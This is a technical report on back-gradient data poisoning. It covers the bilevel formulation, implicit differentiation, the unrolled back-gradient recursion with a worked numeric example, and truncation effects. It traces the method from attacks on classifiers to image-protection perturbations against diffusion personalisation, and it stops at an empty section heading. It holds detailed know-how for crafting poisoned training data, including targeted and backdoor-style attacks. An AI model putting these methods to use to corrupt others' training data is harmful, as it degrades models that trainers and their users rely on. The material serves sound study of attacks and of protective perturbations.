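# Back-gradient data poisoning, from classifiers to image generators

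## Poisoning as an optimisation problem

Data poisoning means altering a model's training data to make the trained model behave in a chosen way. Back-gradient poisoning is one way to choose the alterations. It calculates how a small change to one training example would affect the finished model, tracing the effect through every step of training, and then adjusts the example to bring the model closer to the chosen behaviour. *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues, 2017) introduced it as an attack on classifiers, which sort inputs into categories such as spam and ordinary email. Related methods now make small changes to the pixels of photographs and artworks so that image generators learn badly from them, usually to protect the people pictured or the artists.

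The two literatures use "attacker" and "defender" for opposite parties. Muñoz-González and colleagues call whoever corrupts the data the attacker. *Anti-DreamBooth* (Van Le, Phung and colleagues, 2023), which aims to protect people's photographs, calls the person who trains on the data the attacker and the person who alters it the defender. *Fast and Strong Image Protection against Diffusion Personalization* (Park, Kang and Ahn, 2026) does the same. *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues, 2021) keeps the older usage, so a user protecting their own face is the "attacker" and the party scraping it is the "defender", which the paper acknowledges is odd. To avoid confusion, this report calls whoever alters the data the *perturber* and whoever trains a model on it the *trainer*.

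### Training, and two places to interfere with it

A model is a function with adjustable numbers, its weights, written $w$. Training means looking for weights that make a loss small, where the loss measures how far the model's outputs lie from the right ones on a set of training examples. Gradient descent does this by repetition. At each step the trainer computes the gradient of the loss (its slope with respect to every weight) and moves the weights a little way downhill:

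$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\,\nabla_w \mathcal{L}(D_{\text{tr}}, w_t)$$

Here $D_{\text{tr}}$ is the training set, $\mathcal{L}$ is the training loss and $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of each step. Trainers usually compute each gradient on a small random batch of examples, so the final weights depend on the order of the batches as well as on the random starting weights. A model can reach a low training loss by memorising the training examples, so trainers also measure the loss on a validation set, which is not used in the updates.

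The US standards agency NIST (2025) classifies attacks on machine learning partly by the stage at which they happen. Adversarial examples are used at deployment, when the weights are already fixed. The attacker looks for a small change to an input that makes the model give a wrong output. Poisoning happens during training and changes the weights, so the model can later give wrong outputs on ordinary inputs.

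*MetaPoison* (Huang, Geiping and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the difference with a parrot. The perturber makes imperceptible changes to a small fraction of the training pictures, and the trainer trains a network from scratch on the whole set. The network still recognises an eagle, an owl and a lovebird as birds, but it labels one photograph of a parrot "dog" with high confidence, although nobody has altered that photograph.

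So a perturber only needs a way to add or change training data, and doesn't need access to the deployed model's inputs. Huang and colleagues list several ways to do this: posting images where scrapers will collect them, contributing to a dataset that accepts submissions, or working inside the organisation that assembles the dataset. *SAGE* (2026), a paper on cleaning poisoned data, cites a demonstration that someone could have controlled 0.01% of a dataset such as LAION-400M by buying expired web domains that the dataset still pointed to. Even that small share of 400 million images is about 40,000.

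Radiya-Dixit and colleagues stress that a perturber must commit first. This is a disadvantage, because the perturber cannot revise a picture once the trainer has scraped it, while the trainer can still choose a training method. With adversarial examples, the attacker has the advantage, because the model's owner commits to a defence and the attacker adapts to it.

### The bilevel problem

Muñoz-González and colleagues write the perturber's task as one optimisation inside another. Let $D_p$ be the altered data, $\Phi$ the set of alterations open to the perturber, and $D_{\text{val}}$ a clean validation set. Then the perturber wants

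$$\max_{D_p \in \Phi}\; L(D_{\text{val}}, \hat{w}) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \hat{w} \in \arg\min_{w}\; \mathcal{L}(D_{\text{tr}} \cup D_p,\, w)$$

The perturber chooses, from all permitted alterations, the data that give the highest loss on clean examples, where $\hat w$ must be weights that training on those data would produce. This is a bilevel problem. The outer level is the perturber's goal, and the inner level is the trainer's ordinary work. The trainer is not trying to thwart the perturber, who exploits the fact that the trainer will minimise $\mathcal{L}$ on whatever data turn up.

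The altered data affect the outer goal $L(D_{\text{val}}, \hat{w})$ only by changing the trained weights. For example, suppose the training set is ten numbers, the model is a single weight, and training minimises the sum of squared distances from that weight to the numbers, so that $\hat w$ is their mean. Nine clean numbers average 5, and the perturber controls the tenth, $x_c$, so $\hat w = (45 + x_c)/10$. If the validation set is the single number 5, the outer goal is $(\hat w - 5)^2$. Raising $x_c$ from 5 to 15 moves the weight from 5 to 6 and the validation loss from 0 to 1. At $x_c = 15$, the loss rises with $x_c$ at a rate of $2 \times (6-5) \times \tfrac{1}{10} = 0.2$, which is the derivative of the loss with respect to the weight times the derivative of the weight with respect to $x_c$.

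For a general model the same reasoning gives the chain rule

$$\nabla_{x_c} A = \nabla_{x_c} L + \left(\frac{\partial \hat{w}}{\partial x_c}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla_w L$$

where $A$ is the perturber's goal, here the validation loss. The first term covers any direct effect of the poisoned point on the validation loss. For most models it is zero. It matters for a few, such as kernel support vector machines, which keep some of their training points and consult them when making predictions. In the second term, $\nabla_w L$ is easy to get by backpropagation, the standard way of computing a network's gradients. The hard factor is $\partial \hat w / \partial x_c$, the derivative of the outcome of an entire training run with respect to one example. The mean of ten numbers has a formula that anyone can differentiate, and a neural network's trained weights have none.

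Given that gradient, the attack is a simple loop. Muñoz-González and colleagues train the model with the current poisoned point included, move the point slightly in the direction that raises the validation loss, and return it to $\Phi$ if it has left. They then retrain and repeat until the gain falls below a threshold. They optimise one point at a time, and each update requires a full or partial training run.

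The words "would produce" in the formula are ambiguous for a neural network, because its training loss has many minima and the one the trainer reaches depends on the starting weights and the order of the batches. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) treats a worst case in which the perturber knows the parameters at every iteration and the batch order stays the same before and after poisoning. Huang and colleagues argue that a real perturber knows neither the batch order nor the starting weights. They found that poisons fitted to a single network failed to steer newly initialised ones. A rough solution to the bilevel problem that works across many training runs can therefore be more useful to the perturber than a perfect solution for one run.

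### What the perturber wants, knows and may change

Muñoz-González and colleagues classify outer goals by which inputs the perturber wants misclassified and which errors should result. Harm is *indiscriminate* if the perturber would like any input misclassified, and *targeted* if only certain inputs matter. Errors are *generic* if any wrong answer will do, and *specific* if the perturber wants a particular one. Their experiments on handwritten digits include a generic attack, which raises the error rate over all ten digits, and a specific one, which makes the classifier read 8s as 3s. For specific errors, they change the outer goal by relabelling the validation examples with the wrong answers they want (a set of 8s, all marked "3") and *minimising* the loss on that set. The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) also lists backdoor attacks among the uses of the bilevel form. In these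 attacks, the model misbehaves only when an input contains a chosen trigger, so the attacker must control some inputs at deployment as well as some training data.

"Targeted" means different things in work on classifiers and work on image generators. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025) uses it for attacks that force one chosen test example to receive one chosen label. This is stricter than requiring only a misclassification, and its difficulty varies considerably between examples. In *Targeted Data Protection for Diffusion Model by Matching Training Trajectory* (2025), a targeted perturbation steers the generator towards a wrong picture that the perturber has chosen, whereas an untargeted one degrades whatever the generator learns.

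Attacks also differ in what the perturber knows. A perturber with perfect knowledge has the training data, the learning algorithm and the trained weights. Muñoz-González and colleagues concede that this may not represent practical cases, and use it to find the most damage an attack could do. A perturber with limited knowledge uses similar data from another source in place of the training data, or a *surrogate model* in place of the trainer's unknown one. The attack then depends on *transfer*, the effect that a perturbation computed on one model has when the trainer trains another. NIST uses the terms white-box, grey-box and black-box for roughly the same range.

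Van Le and colleagues argued reasonably in 2023 that near-perfect knowledge was a practical assumption for image generators. Stable Diffusion was then the only high-quality text-to-image model with public weights, and people who fine-tuned it tended to keep the default prompt in the published code. Their "adverse" settings drop parts of that assumption.

The last choice is what $\Phi$ allows. The 2017 attack adds points to the training set. Typically the perturber copies an existing example, gives it a wrong label, and then optimises its features while keeping the label fixed. This suits systems that learn from their users' feedback, such as PDFRate, an online malware detector that let users confirm or reject its verdicts. Often, though, someone else assigns the labels. NIST gives the example of malware, where an attacker can submit a file but antivirus software labels it. *Clean-label* poisoning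 fits that situation because the perturber makes small changes to examples and leaves their correct labels alone. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* covers both approaches in one scheme, which limits changes to features and changes to labels separately. Setting the label limit to zero gives clean-label poisoning, and setting the feature limit to zero gives pure label-flipping.

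Clean-label attacks are harder to spot, but each altered example has less effect. According to *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022), a survey of poisoning research, clean-label attacks that aim at indiscriminate damage usually assume control of a much larger share of the training set. That much control is hard to get for an outsider trying to spoil a company's classifier, but much easier for someone altering their own photographs before posting them, because they may supply nearly every picture of themselves that a trainer can find.

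### The perturbation budget and projected gradient descent

Clean-label poisoning needs a definition of a "small" change. The usual one is a *perturbation budget*, the most that any pixel value may change. For a perturbation $\delta$ and budget $\varepsilon$, the condition is $\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$, where the $L_\infty$ norm is the largest absolute entry in $\delta$. Huang and colleagues allow 8 brightness levels out of 255, along with a slight shift of colours. Park and colleagues allow 12 out of 255, so a pixel value of 100 may become anything from 88 to 112. The budget restricts each value separately, so all 786,432 colour values in a 512-by-512 picture may change at once.

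A budget only roughly indicates how visible a change is, so comparing methods at equal budgets is not entirely fair. Park and colleagues ran ten protection methods at a budget of 12/255, and the methods' LPIPS scores on faces still ranged from 0.174 to 0.244. LPIPS measures the perceived difference between two images, and lower scores mean less visible changes.

The standard way to search within a budget is *projected gradient descent*, or PGD. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it as

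$$x^{k+1} = \Pi\!\left(x^{k} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x J(x^{k})\big)\right)$$

where $J$ stands for the quantity the perturber wants to raise. (The name says descent, but the sign of the step depends on whether the perturber is minimising or maximising.) The function $\mathrm{sgn}$ keeps only the direction of each slope, so every pixel value with a nonzero slope moves by exactly $\alpha$, up or down. The projection $\Pi$ then clips any value that has left the budget. With a budget of 12 levels and steps of 2, a value that keeps moving the same way reaches its limit after six steps and stays there unless the gradient changes sign.

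Mądry and colleagues studied PGD as an attack on trained classifiers. They started it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured from this that no method relying on gradients alone would do much better. Because the classifiers' weights were fixed, these results do not show how well PGD works when every change to a pixel also changes the weights.

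How the gradient is computed matters more than the loop itself. For an adversarial example, one backward pass through a fixed network gives $\nabla_x J$, but the correct gradient for poisoning is the one in the chain rule above, which runs through training. Two methods can use the same budget and an identical PGD loop, and differ only in whether they compute that gradient, approximate it, or use the fixed-network gradient instead.

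### Diffusion models and personalisation

Most image-protection work concerns diffusion models, which generate pictures by removing noise. *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Ho, Jain and Abbeel, 2020) set out the training method in its now familiar form. Each training step takes an image, picks one of 1,000 noise levels at random, and mixes in that much random noise. The network receives the noisy image and the noise level and predicts the noise, and the loss is the squared error of that prediction. To generate a picture, the network starts from pure noise and removes a little of it at a time.

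Running this on full-size pictures is expensive. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, first train an encoder $\mathcal{E}$ that compresses an image into a smaller grid of numbers, its latent, and a decoder that turns latents back into images. The diffusion model then works entirely on latents. If the encoder shrinks each side eightfold, a 512-by-512 picture becomes a 64-by-64 grid. A text prompt $c$ enters the network through extra layers, and the noise-prediction loss becomes

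$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{noise}}(\theta; x) = \mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\,\big\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c)\big\|_2^2, \qquad z_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,\mathcal{E}(x) + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon$$

where $\theta$ are the network's weights, $\epsilon$ is the added noise, $\epsilon_\theta$ is the network's prediction of it, and $\bar\alpha_t$ falls as the noise level $t$ rises. Stable Diffusion, the family of open models in most of the experiments on image protection, has this design. For a perturber it has two awkward features. The perturbation sits in the pixels, but it reaches the diffusion model only after passing through the encoder. And the loss is an average over random noise and noise levels, so any gradient the perturber computes is an estimate from a few draws.

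A general model of this kind cannot draw a particular private individual on request. *Personalisation* adds that ability by fine-tuning, which means continuing to train an existing model on a little new data. Ruiz, Li and colleagues (2022), in *DreamBooth*, do it with three to five photographs. They caption each one with a rare, nearly meaningless word and a class noun, as in "a [V] dog", so that the model ties the rare word to this one subject. Fine-tuning on so few images tends to erode what the model knows about dogs in general. To counter this, they have the original model generate up to about 1,000 pictures of ordinary dogs and add a second loss term that keeps the fine-tuned model able to reproduce them:

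$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DB}}(\theta; x) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{noise}}(\theta; x) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{noise}}(\theta; x_{\text{prior}})$$

The weight $\lambda$ balances the two terms. A perturber's pictures enter only the first, because the trainer generates $x_{\text{prior}}$ privately. For Stable Diffusion, the procedure takes around 1,000 steps, or five minutes on one A100 data-centre graphics processor.

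DreamBooth in its original form updates all of the network's layers. Many trainers now use LoRA instead, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, devised for language models. It freezes each original weight matrix $W_0$ and learns a correction that is the product of two thin matrices:

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

If $W_0$ is 12,288 by 12,288, it holds about 151 million numbers. A rank-2 correction, in which $B$ has two columns and $A$ has two rows, holds 49,152. $B$ starts at zero, so fine-tuning begins from the original model. The trainer's choice between LoRA and full fine-tuning determines which weights the perturber's altered photographs can change.

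Protecting photographs against personalisation is then another bilevel problem. Van Le and colleagues state it much as follows, for photographs $x_i$ with perturbations $\delta_i$:

$$\min_{\delta}\; A(\theta^*) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \theta^* = \arg\min_\theta \sum_i \mathcal{L}_{\text{DB}}(\theta;\, x_i + \delta_i), \qquad \|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

Here $A$ measures how well the fine-tuned model reproduces the person, and the perturber wants it low. The inner level has the same form as in the classifier problem. The outer level is harder to define, because the failure of a portrait can't be computed the way a classifier's error can. Van Le and colleagues count a protection as successful if the generated pictures are badly distorted, show no recognisable person, or show the wrong person, and they know of no single measure that covers all three. Generating a picture also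 takes a long series of random denoising steps, and they judged it impossible to differentiate through the whole series.

They therefore replace $A$ with something they can differentiate, the noise-prediction loss on the perturbed photographs, which the perturber increases. This is also the first term of the loss that the trainer then reduces for a thousand steps, so a high value before fine-tuning does not guarantee bad pictures after it.

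## Computing the gradient through training

There are two main ways to compute the difficult factor in the chain rule, $\partial \hat w/\partial x_c$. The older one relies only on the fact that training ended at a minimum. Back-gradient optimisation follows the training updates one by one. Both give a *gradient through training*, which papers on tuning learning algorithms call a hypergradient or metagradient. For a well-behaved loss with a single minimum, the two methods agree once training has run long enough.

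### Using only the end point of training

At a minimum of the training loss, the slope with respect to every weight is zero. If the perturber moves the poisoned point and the trainer retrains, the weights settle at a new minimum, where the slope is zero again. So, leaving the clean data out of the notation,

$$\nabla_w \mathcal{L}\big(x_c, \hat w(x_c)\big) = 0 \quad\text{for every } x_c$$

Differentiating both sides with respect to $x_c$ gives

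$$\nabla_{x_c}\nabla_w \mathcal{L} + \left(\frac{\partial \hat w}{\partial x_c}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla_w^2 \mathcal{L} = 0$$

The first term is the slope that appears at the old weights when the point moves. The second is the change in slope as the weights move in response, and the two have to cancel. The matrix $\nabla_w^2\mathcal{L}$ is the Hessian, which holds one second derivative for each pair of weights. If it has an inverse, the equation can be solved for $\partial \hat w/\partial x_c$, and the chain rule becomes

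$$\nabla_{x_c} A = \nabla_{x_c} L - \big(\nabla_{x_c}\nabla_w \mathcal{L}\big)\big(\nabla_w^2 \mathcal{L}\big)^{-1}\nabla_w L$$

This is *implicit differentiation*. It requires only second derivatives at the point where training stopped, not a formula for the trained weights. In the earlier example, where the trained weight was the mean of ten numbers, the Hessian is 20 and the mixed derivative is $-2$, so the derivative of the weight with respect to one number is $2/20$, or one tenth, as before.

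*Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2012) applied the idea to a classifier that separates two classes with the widest possible margin. Training gives each example a coefficient, which is zero for examples beyond the margin on the correct side, a maximum value for those that violate the margin, and something in between for those exactly on it. A tiny movement of the poisoned point changes these coefficients smoothly, as long as no example changes group. The linear system then has one unknown for each example on the margin and one for the boundary's offset, and it has an explicit solution.

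Because of that proviso, Biggio and colleagues take small steps of fixed length. A long step could move training points between the groups, and the new solution would then take a lot of computation to find. Their gradient is proportional to the poisoned point's own coefficient. If the point drifts to where the classifier labels it correctly and outside the margin, the coefficient falls to zero and the attack stalls.

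Mei and Zhu (2015), in *Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners*, extended the method to a broad family of learners with convex training losses, where every minimum is global. They let the perturber alter the features of all the training examples together. In logistic regression with a penalty on large weights, the Hessian always has an inverse. Ordinary least squares is simpler because its weights are a linear function of the target values, so a perturber who wants to flip the sign of one coefficient can directly calculate the smallest change to those values. If the change is measured by the sum of squares, the best attack spreads it over the data, and if it is measured by the sum of absolute values, the best attack alters a single value.

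LASSO, a form of linear regression, is harder to differentiate through. It penalises the sum of the weights' absolute values, which sets many weights to exactly zero, where the absolute value has a kink. Any number between $-1$ and $1$ could serve as the slope there, so in principle a perturber would have to explore many directions. In *Is Feature Selection Secure against Training Data Poisoning?*, Xiao, Biggio and colleagues (2015) noticed that the condition for a minimum allows only one value, because the penalty's slope must exactly balance the slope of the prediction error at the trained weights. For each feature of the poisoned point, they solve a linear system with one unknown per weight plus one for the offset. They detected malware in PDF files from counts of 114 keywords, so the system had 115 unknowns, few enough to solve almost instantly.

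### Avoiding the full Hessian

Neural networks have far more weights. According to Muñoz-González and colleagues, forming and inverting the Hessian for $p$ weights takes time of order $p^3$ and memory of order $p^2$. A network with a million weights is small by current standards, but its Hessian has $10^{12}$ entries, which take up four terabytes at four bytes each. Inverting it takes on the order of $10^{18}$ operations, and the perturber would have to repeat this every time the poisoned point moved.

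Much of that work is unnecessary, because the formula uses the inverse only to multiply one vector. The perturber can instead solve

$$\big(\nabla_w^2 \mathcal{L}\big)\,v = \nabla_w L$$

for $v$, and then compute $\nabla_{x_c} A = \nabla_{x_c} L - (\nabla_{x_c}\nabla_w \mathcal{L})\,v$. The usual solver is the method of *conjugate gradients*. It treats the solution as the bottom of a quadratic bowl and descends along a series of directions, chosen so that progress along a new one does not undo progress along the earlier ones. With exact arithmetic it finishes within $p$ rounds, and in practice it is stopped once the remaining error is small. It never needs the Hessian itself, only the product of the Hessian with one vector in each round.

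A *Hessian-vector product* costs little more than a gradient. The Hessian describes how the gradient changes as the weights move, so it is enough to move the weights slightly along $v$ and compare:

$$\big(\nabla_w^2 \mathcal{L}\big)\,v \approx \frac{\nabla_w \mathcal{L}(w + r v) - \nabla_w \mathcal{L}(w)}{r}$$

The same trick gives the mixed product $(\nabla_{x_c}\nabla_w \mathcal{L})\,v$, by comparing the gradient with respect to $x_c$ at the two sets of weights.

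If $r$ is large, the approximation is crude, and if it is tiny, subtracting two nearly identical vectors loses most of the significant digits. Pearlmutter (1993), in *Fast Exact Multiplication by the Hessian*, avoided this problem by differentiating each line of the gradient calculation with respect to $r$ at $r = 0$. The result is exact and takes about as much computation as the gradient. Domke (2012), in *Generic Methods for Optimization-Based Modeling*, kept the finite difference but took it between the gradients at $w + rv$ and $w - rv$, and found it accurate to several digits even when each product was used to compute the next.

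These shortcuts make the implicit gradient practical for larger models, but they still rely on its main assumption, that the slope of the training loss is zero. If training stops early, the formula still returns a value, but not the derivative of the weights that training produced. Domke ran into this with models that remove noise from an image, or label its parts, by minimising an energy function. On a small problem he tried stopping thresholds from $10^{-1}$ to $10^{-8}$, and $10^{-4}$ was the loosest that did not send the outer optimisation in bad directions. On a larger denoising problem, the implicit method was slow and still suffered from incomplete convergence. The training error sometimes rose when he added filters to the model, which should only have helped.

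Training a neural network to that precision usually takes too much computation, and trainers have little reason to do it. Muñoz-González and colleagues add that it may be hard even to write down suitable conditions for a minimum in all the parameters. The Hessian also has no inverse if some weights are redundant, and it may have negative curvature away from a minimum. Pearlmutter notes that conjugate gradients can then minimise the squared error of the linear system instead, but this squares its condition number, the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest. A higher condition number generally means slower convergence.

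### The back-gradient recursion

The way out is to stop asking about the minimum. Suppose the trainer makes exactly $T$ updates from fixed starting weights $w_0$:

$$w_t = w_{t-1} - \eta\,\nabla_w \mathcal{L}(x_c, w_{t-1}), \qquad t = 1, \dots, T$$

Whether or not training has converged, $w_T$ is a function of $x_c$, computed by applying the same formula $T$ times. The perturber can differentiate through all $T$ steps, which is called *unrolling*. Domke recommends a fixed number of steps over a convergence threshold, because with a threshold a tiny change in the data could add or remove a step and change the result abruptly.

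Let $s_t$ be the derivative of the perturber's goal with respect to the weights after step $t$. At the end of training it is the ordinary validation gradient, which backpropagation supplies:

$$s_T = \nabla_w L(D_{\text{val}}, w_T)$$

Now take one update. The poisoned point affects $w_t$ in two ways. It appears in the gradient used for that update, and it has already influenced $w_{t-1}$ through the updates before. The first effect adds a contribution to the poison gradient, whose running total is $G$ (starting at $G_T = 0$):

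$$G_{t-1} = G_t - \eta\,\big(\nabla_{x_c}\nabla_w \mathcal{L}(x_c, w_{t-1})\big)\,s_t$$

The second effect passes through $w_{t-1}$, so the weight gradient has to go back one step. Differentiating the update rule with respect to $w_{t-1}$ gives $I - \eta\nabla_w^2\mathcal{L}$, where $I$ is the identity matrix, and therefore

$$s_{t-1} = s_t - \eta\,\big(\nabla_w^2 \mathcal{L}(x_c, w_{t-1})\big)\,s_t$$

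Repeating both lines for $t = T, T-1, \dots, 1$ accounts for every way the point influenced the final weights. The resulting gradient is $\nabla_{x_c} A = \nabla_{x_c} L + G_0$, which holds whether or not $w_T$ is a minimum.

Each backward step takes two matrix-vector products, which the methods above compute without forming either matrix. The backward pass therefore takes time proportional to $T$, as training does. Mehmood, Knoll and Ochs (2026), in *Understanding the Curse of Unrolling*, put the computation for a backward step at three to four times that for the training step it differentiates. For $T = 200$, training and differentiating together take about as much computation as 800 to 1,000 ordinary training steps.

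The derivative could also be computed forwards, alongside training, by tracking how each weight responds to each feature of the poisoned point. For a 28-by-28 image, this would take 784 numbers per weight. Going backwards takes only one number per weight, because the only output being differentiated is the validation loss. However, the backward recursion needs the earlier weights in reverse order. Muñoz-González and colleagues recover these weights by undoing the training updates, so they don't have to store them.

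The recursion predates its use in poisoning. Domke derived it for his image models, with a short chain-rule proof, and Maclaurin, Duvenaud and Adams (2015), in *Gradient-based Hyperparameter Optimization through Reversible Learning*, used a version for training with momentum to tune settings such as learning rates. They also pointed out that training data can be treated as another setting. They started with ten blank images, one for each digit, and adjusted the pixels so that a model trained on those ten would do well on 10,000 validation examples. Poisoning uses the same gradient but adjusts the pixels in the opposite direction, to increase the validation error.

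### The attack loop

The recursion supplies the gradient that the attack loop described earlier needs. In each round, the perturber trains the model for $T$ steps on the clean data together with the mislabelled point $(x_c, y_c)$, computes $s_T$ on the clean validation set and runs the recursion back to the first step. The perturber then updates the point with step size $\beta$, and repeats the round until the validation loss barely rises:

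$$x_c \leftarrow \Pi_\Phi\big(x_c + \beta\,\nabla_{x_c} A\big)$$

The label stays fixed because a gradient describes small changes, and a label cannot change slightly from "spam" towards "not spam". Mei and Zhu left attacks on discrete labels to future work for the same reason. The permitted set may depend on the label, to ensure that the altered example still receives the label the perturber expects.

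The projection $\Pi_\Phi$ serves the same purpose as clipping in PGD, but the 2017 attack moves each feature in proportion to its slope, while PGD uses only the slope's sign. Xiao and colleagues also set each step's length with a line search, which shortens the step until the gain is good enough.

Some features, such as the number of times a keyword appears in a PDF file, can't change by small amounts. For these, Xiao and colleagues suggest using the gradient to guide a search. The perturber changes the features where the gradient is steepest, one at a time, tests each altered example, and keeps the one that does the most damage.

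To place several poisoned points, the perturber cycles through them repeatedly, adjusting one at a time while holding the others fixed. Xiao and colleagues prefer this to fixing each point once it is added, because early points can still be adjusted to suit later ones. It multiplies the computation, since each adjustment of each point involves another round of training.

### A worked example

A model with one weight is enough to check the recursion by hand. Let the training loss be

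$$\mathcal{L}(x, w) = \tfrac12 (w-1)^2 + \tfrac12 (w x)^2$$

The first term stands for the clean data, which pull the weight towards 1. The second is the squared error of the model's prediction $wx$ on a poisoned example with input $x$ and label 0. The perturber wants the weight far from 1, so the outer goal is $A = \tfrac12(w-1)^2$. Training runs for two steps, with $x = 1$, $w_0 = 0$ and $\eta = 0.25$.

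The derivatives needed are

$$\nabla_w \mathcal{L} = (w - 1) + w x^2, \qquad \nabla_w^2\mathcal{L} = 1 + x^2 = 2, \qquad \nabla_x\nabla_w\mathcal{L} = 2wx = 2w$$

The slope at $w_0 = 0$ is $-1$, so the first update gives $w_1 = 0.25$. The slope at $w_1$ is $-0.5$, so the second update gives $w_2 = 0.375$.

The backward pass starts from the validation gradient, $s_2 = w_2 - 1 = -0.625$. Going back over the second update uses $w_1 = 0.25$:

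$$G_1 = 0 - 0.25 \times (2 \times 0.25) \times (-0.625) = 0.078125$$

$$s_1 = -0.625 - 0.25 \times 2 \times (-0.625) = -0.3125$$

The backward step through the first update uses $w_0 = 0$, where the mixed derivative is zero, so it adds nothing and $G_0 = 0.078125$. The derivative is zero because a model with weight 0 predicts 0 for any input, and changing $x$ can't affect its first update.

Two steps are few enough to differentiate directly. The first gives $w_1 = 0.25$ for any $x$, and the second gives

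$$w_2 = 0.25 - 0.25\,\big(-0.75 + 0.25x^2\big) = 0.4375 - 0.0625\,x^2$$

The derivative of $w_2$ is $-0.125x$, which is $-0.125$ at $x = 1$. Multiplying by $w_2 - 1 = -0.625$ gives 0.078125 again. The gradient is positive, so the perturber should raise $x$. Adding the gradient to $x$ gives 1.078125, which raises the outer loss from about 0.1953 to 0.2017. If the permitted set stopped at $x = 1$, the projection would cancel that move.

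The example also shows the effect of a mistake that is easy to make in code. Both second derivatives must be evaluated at the weights *before* the update, as in Domke's proof, but the algorithm that Muñoz-González and colleagues print evaluates them at $w_t$, after the update. Following that algorithm literally, but with the correct weight history, gives 0.15625 here, twice the right answer. The difference matters less with small learning rates, because the weights change little between steps.

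If training continued to convergence, the weight would reach $\hat w = 1/(1 + x^2) = 0.5$. The implicit formula then gives

$$-(2 \times 0.5) \times \tfrac12 \times (0.5 - 1) = 0.25$$

The two-step gradient is less than a third of that. Both are correct, for different trainers: 0.078125 for one who stops after two steps and 0.25 for one who trains to the end. Running the recursion for more steps closes the gap:

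| Training steps | Final weight | Response of the weight to $x$ | Gradient for $x$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.250 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.375 | −0.125 | 0.078 |
| 3 | 0.438 | −0.250 | 0.141 |
| 5 | 0.484 | −0.406 | 0.209 |
| 10 | 0.500 | −0.495 | 0.248 |
| Full convergence | 0.500 | −0.500 | 0.250 |

### What truncation changes

Muñoz-González and colleagues truncate by shortening the training run inside the attack. They use 200 steps for a small neural network, 100 for logistic regression and 80 for Adaline, an early linear classifier, and they chose these numbers to get stable gradients. For logistic regression on handwritten digits, they use 60. The gradient is computed for the short run, so it is an approximation if the trainer runs more steps.

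A perturber can also train for longer and differentiate only the last few steps. *Truncated Back-propagation for Bilevel Optimization*, by Shaban, Cheng and colleagues, describes this kind of truncation as a heuristic with promising results whose theory was still unclear. In the worked example, differentiating the last two steps of a fully converged run gives 0.1875, or 75% of the final gradient, whereas training for only two steps and differentiating both gives 31%.

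This works because the influence of early steps fades. Each time the weight gradient goes back one step, the recursion multiplies it by $I - \eta\nabla_w^2\mathcal{L}$. In the example that factor is one half, so each earlier step counts half as much as the next. Once the weights have settled, the contributions form a geometric series, and adding up infinitely many of them gives

$$\eta\sum_{j=0}^{\infty}\big(I - \eta\nabla_w^2\mathcal{L}\big)^j = \big(\nabla_w^2\mathcal{L}\big)^{-1}$$

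which is the inverse Hessian in the implicit formula. Truncation cuts the series short. It costs little in directions where the loss curves steeply and more where it is almost flat, because there the factor is close to one and old steps keep their influence.

Even when nothing is cut, the derivative can converge more slowly than the weights. After two steps in the example, the error in the weight has fallen by three quarters and the error in its response to $x$ by only one quarter. Mehmood and colleagues bound the derivative's error after $k$ steps by

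$$\rho^k\,\dot e_0 + k\,\rho^{k-1}\,\Gamma\,e_0$$

Here $e_0$ and $\dot e_0$ are the starting errors in the weights and in the derivative, $\rho < 1$ is the factor by which each step shrinks the weights' error, and $\Gamma$ measures how strongly errors in the weights disturb the derivative. The factor $k$ lets the second term grow before it shrinks.

Scieur, Gidel and colleagues (2022) named the effect in *The Curse of Unrolling* and studied it for quadratic losses. They found that the learning rates that bring the weights to the minimum fastest can make the derivative less accurate for a number of steps proportional to the condition number. Smaller learning rates avoid this but converge more slowly in the end. When the poisoned point has no direct effect on the first update, as in the worked example, their bound on the error falls steadily for learning rates below $\sqrt2$ divided by the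 largest curvature, or about 0.71 for a curvature of 2.

With a learning rate of 0.9 in the same example, the weight still converges, and after three steps it has reached 0.756, closer to 0.5 than where it started. But its response to $x$ is then $+0.972$, while the converged value is $-0.5$. The gradient for $x$ therefore has the wrong sign, $-0.237$ instead of $0.25$, and a perturber who used it against a trainer who trains to convergence would move the point the wrong way. An error in size alone matters less, particularly for an attack that uses only the sign of each slope.

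Mehmood and colleagues show that leaving the early steps out of the derivative weakens the troublesome term and frees computation for more training. If a backward step takes three times as much computation as a training step, a perturber who could run and differentiate 500 steps could instead run 800 and differentiate the last 400. Starting each new training run from the previous run's weights has a similar effect. The poisoned point has moved only slightly, so those weights are already close to the new minimum and the bad early steps largely disappear. Xiao and colleagues had used these warm starts only to save time.

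These guarantees assume that every training step brings the weights closer to a single minimum. The assumption holds for convex losses with enough curvature and a suitable learning rate, but generally not for neural networks. A warm start is also riskier with a network, because a real trainer starting from scratch may end at a different minimum from the one the perturber has been following.

Domke's experiments offer some support for short runs. On a small image-denoising task, models trained with very few inner steps did worse, but with 15 steps his two faster variants had about the same error as the implicit one, and the fastest needed much less computation. However, he used the same fixed number of steps when he applied the finished models, so his gradient was exact for the procedure he ran. A perturber can't fix the number of steps this way, because the trainer decides how long to train.

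## Running training backwards without storing it

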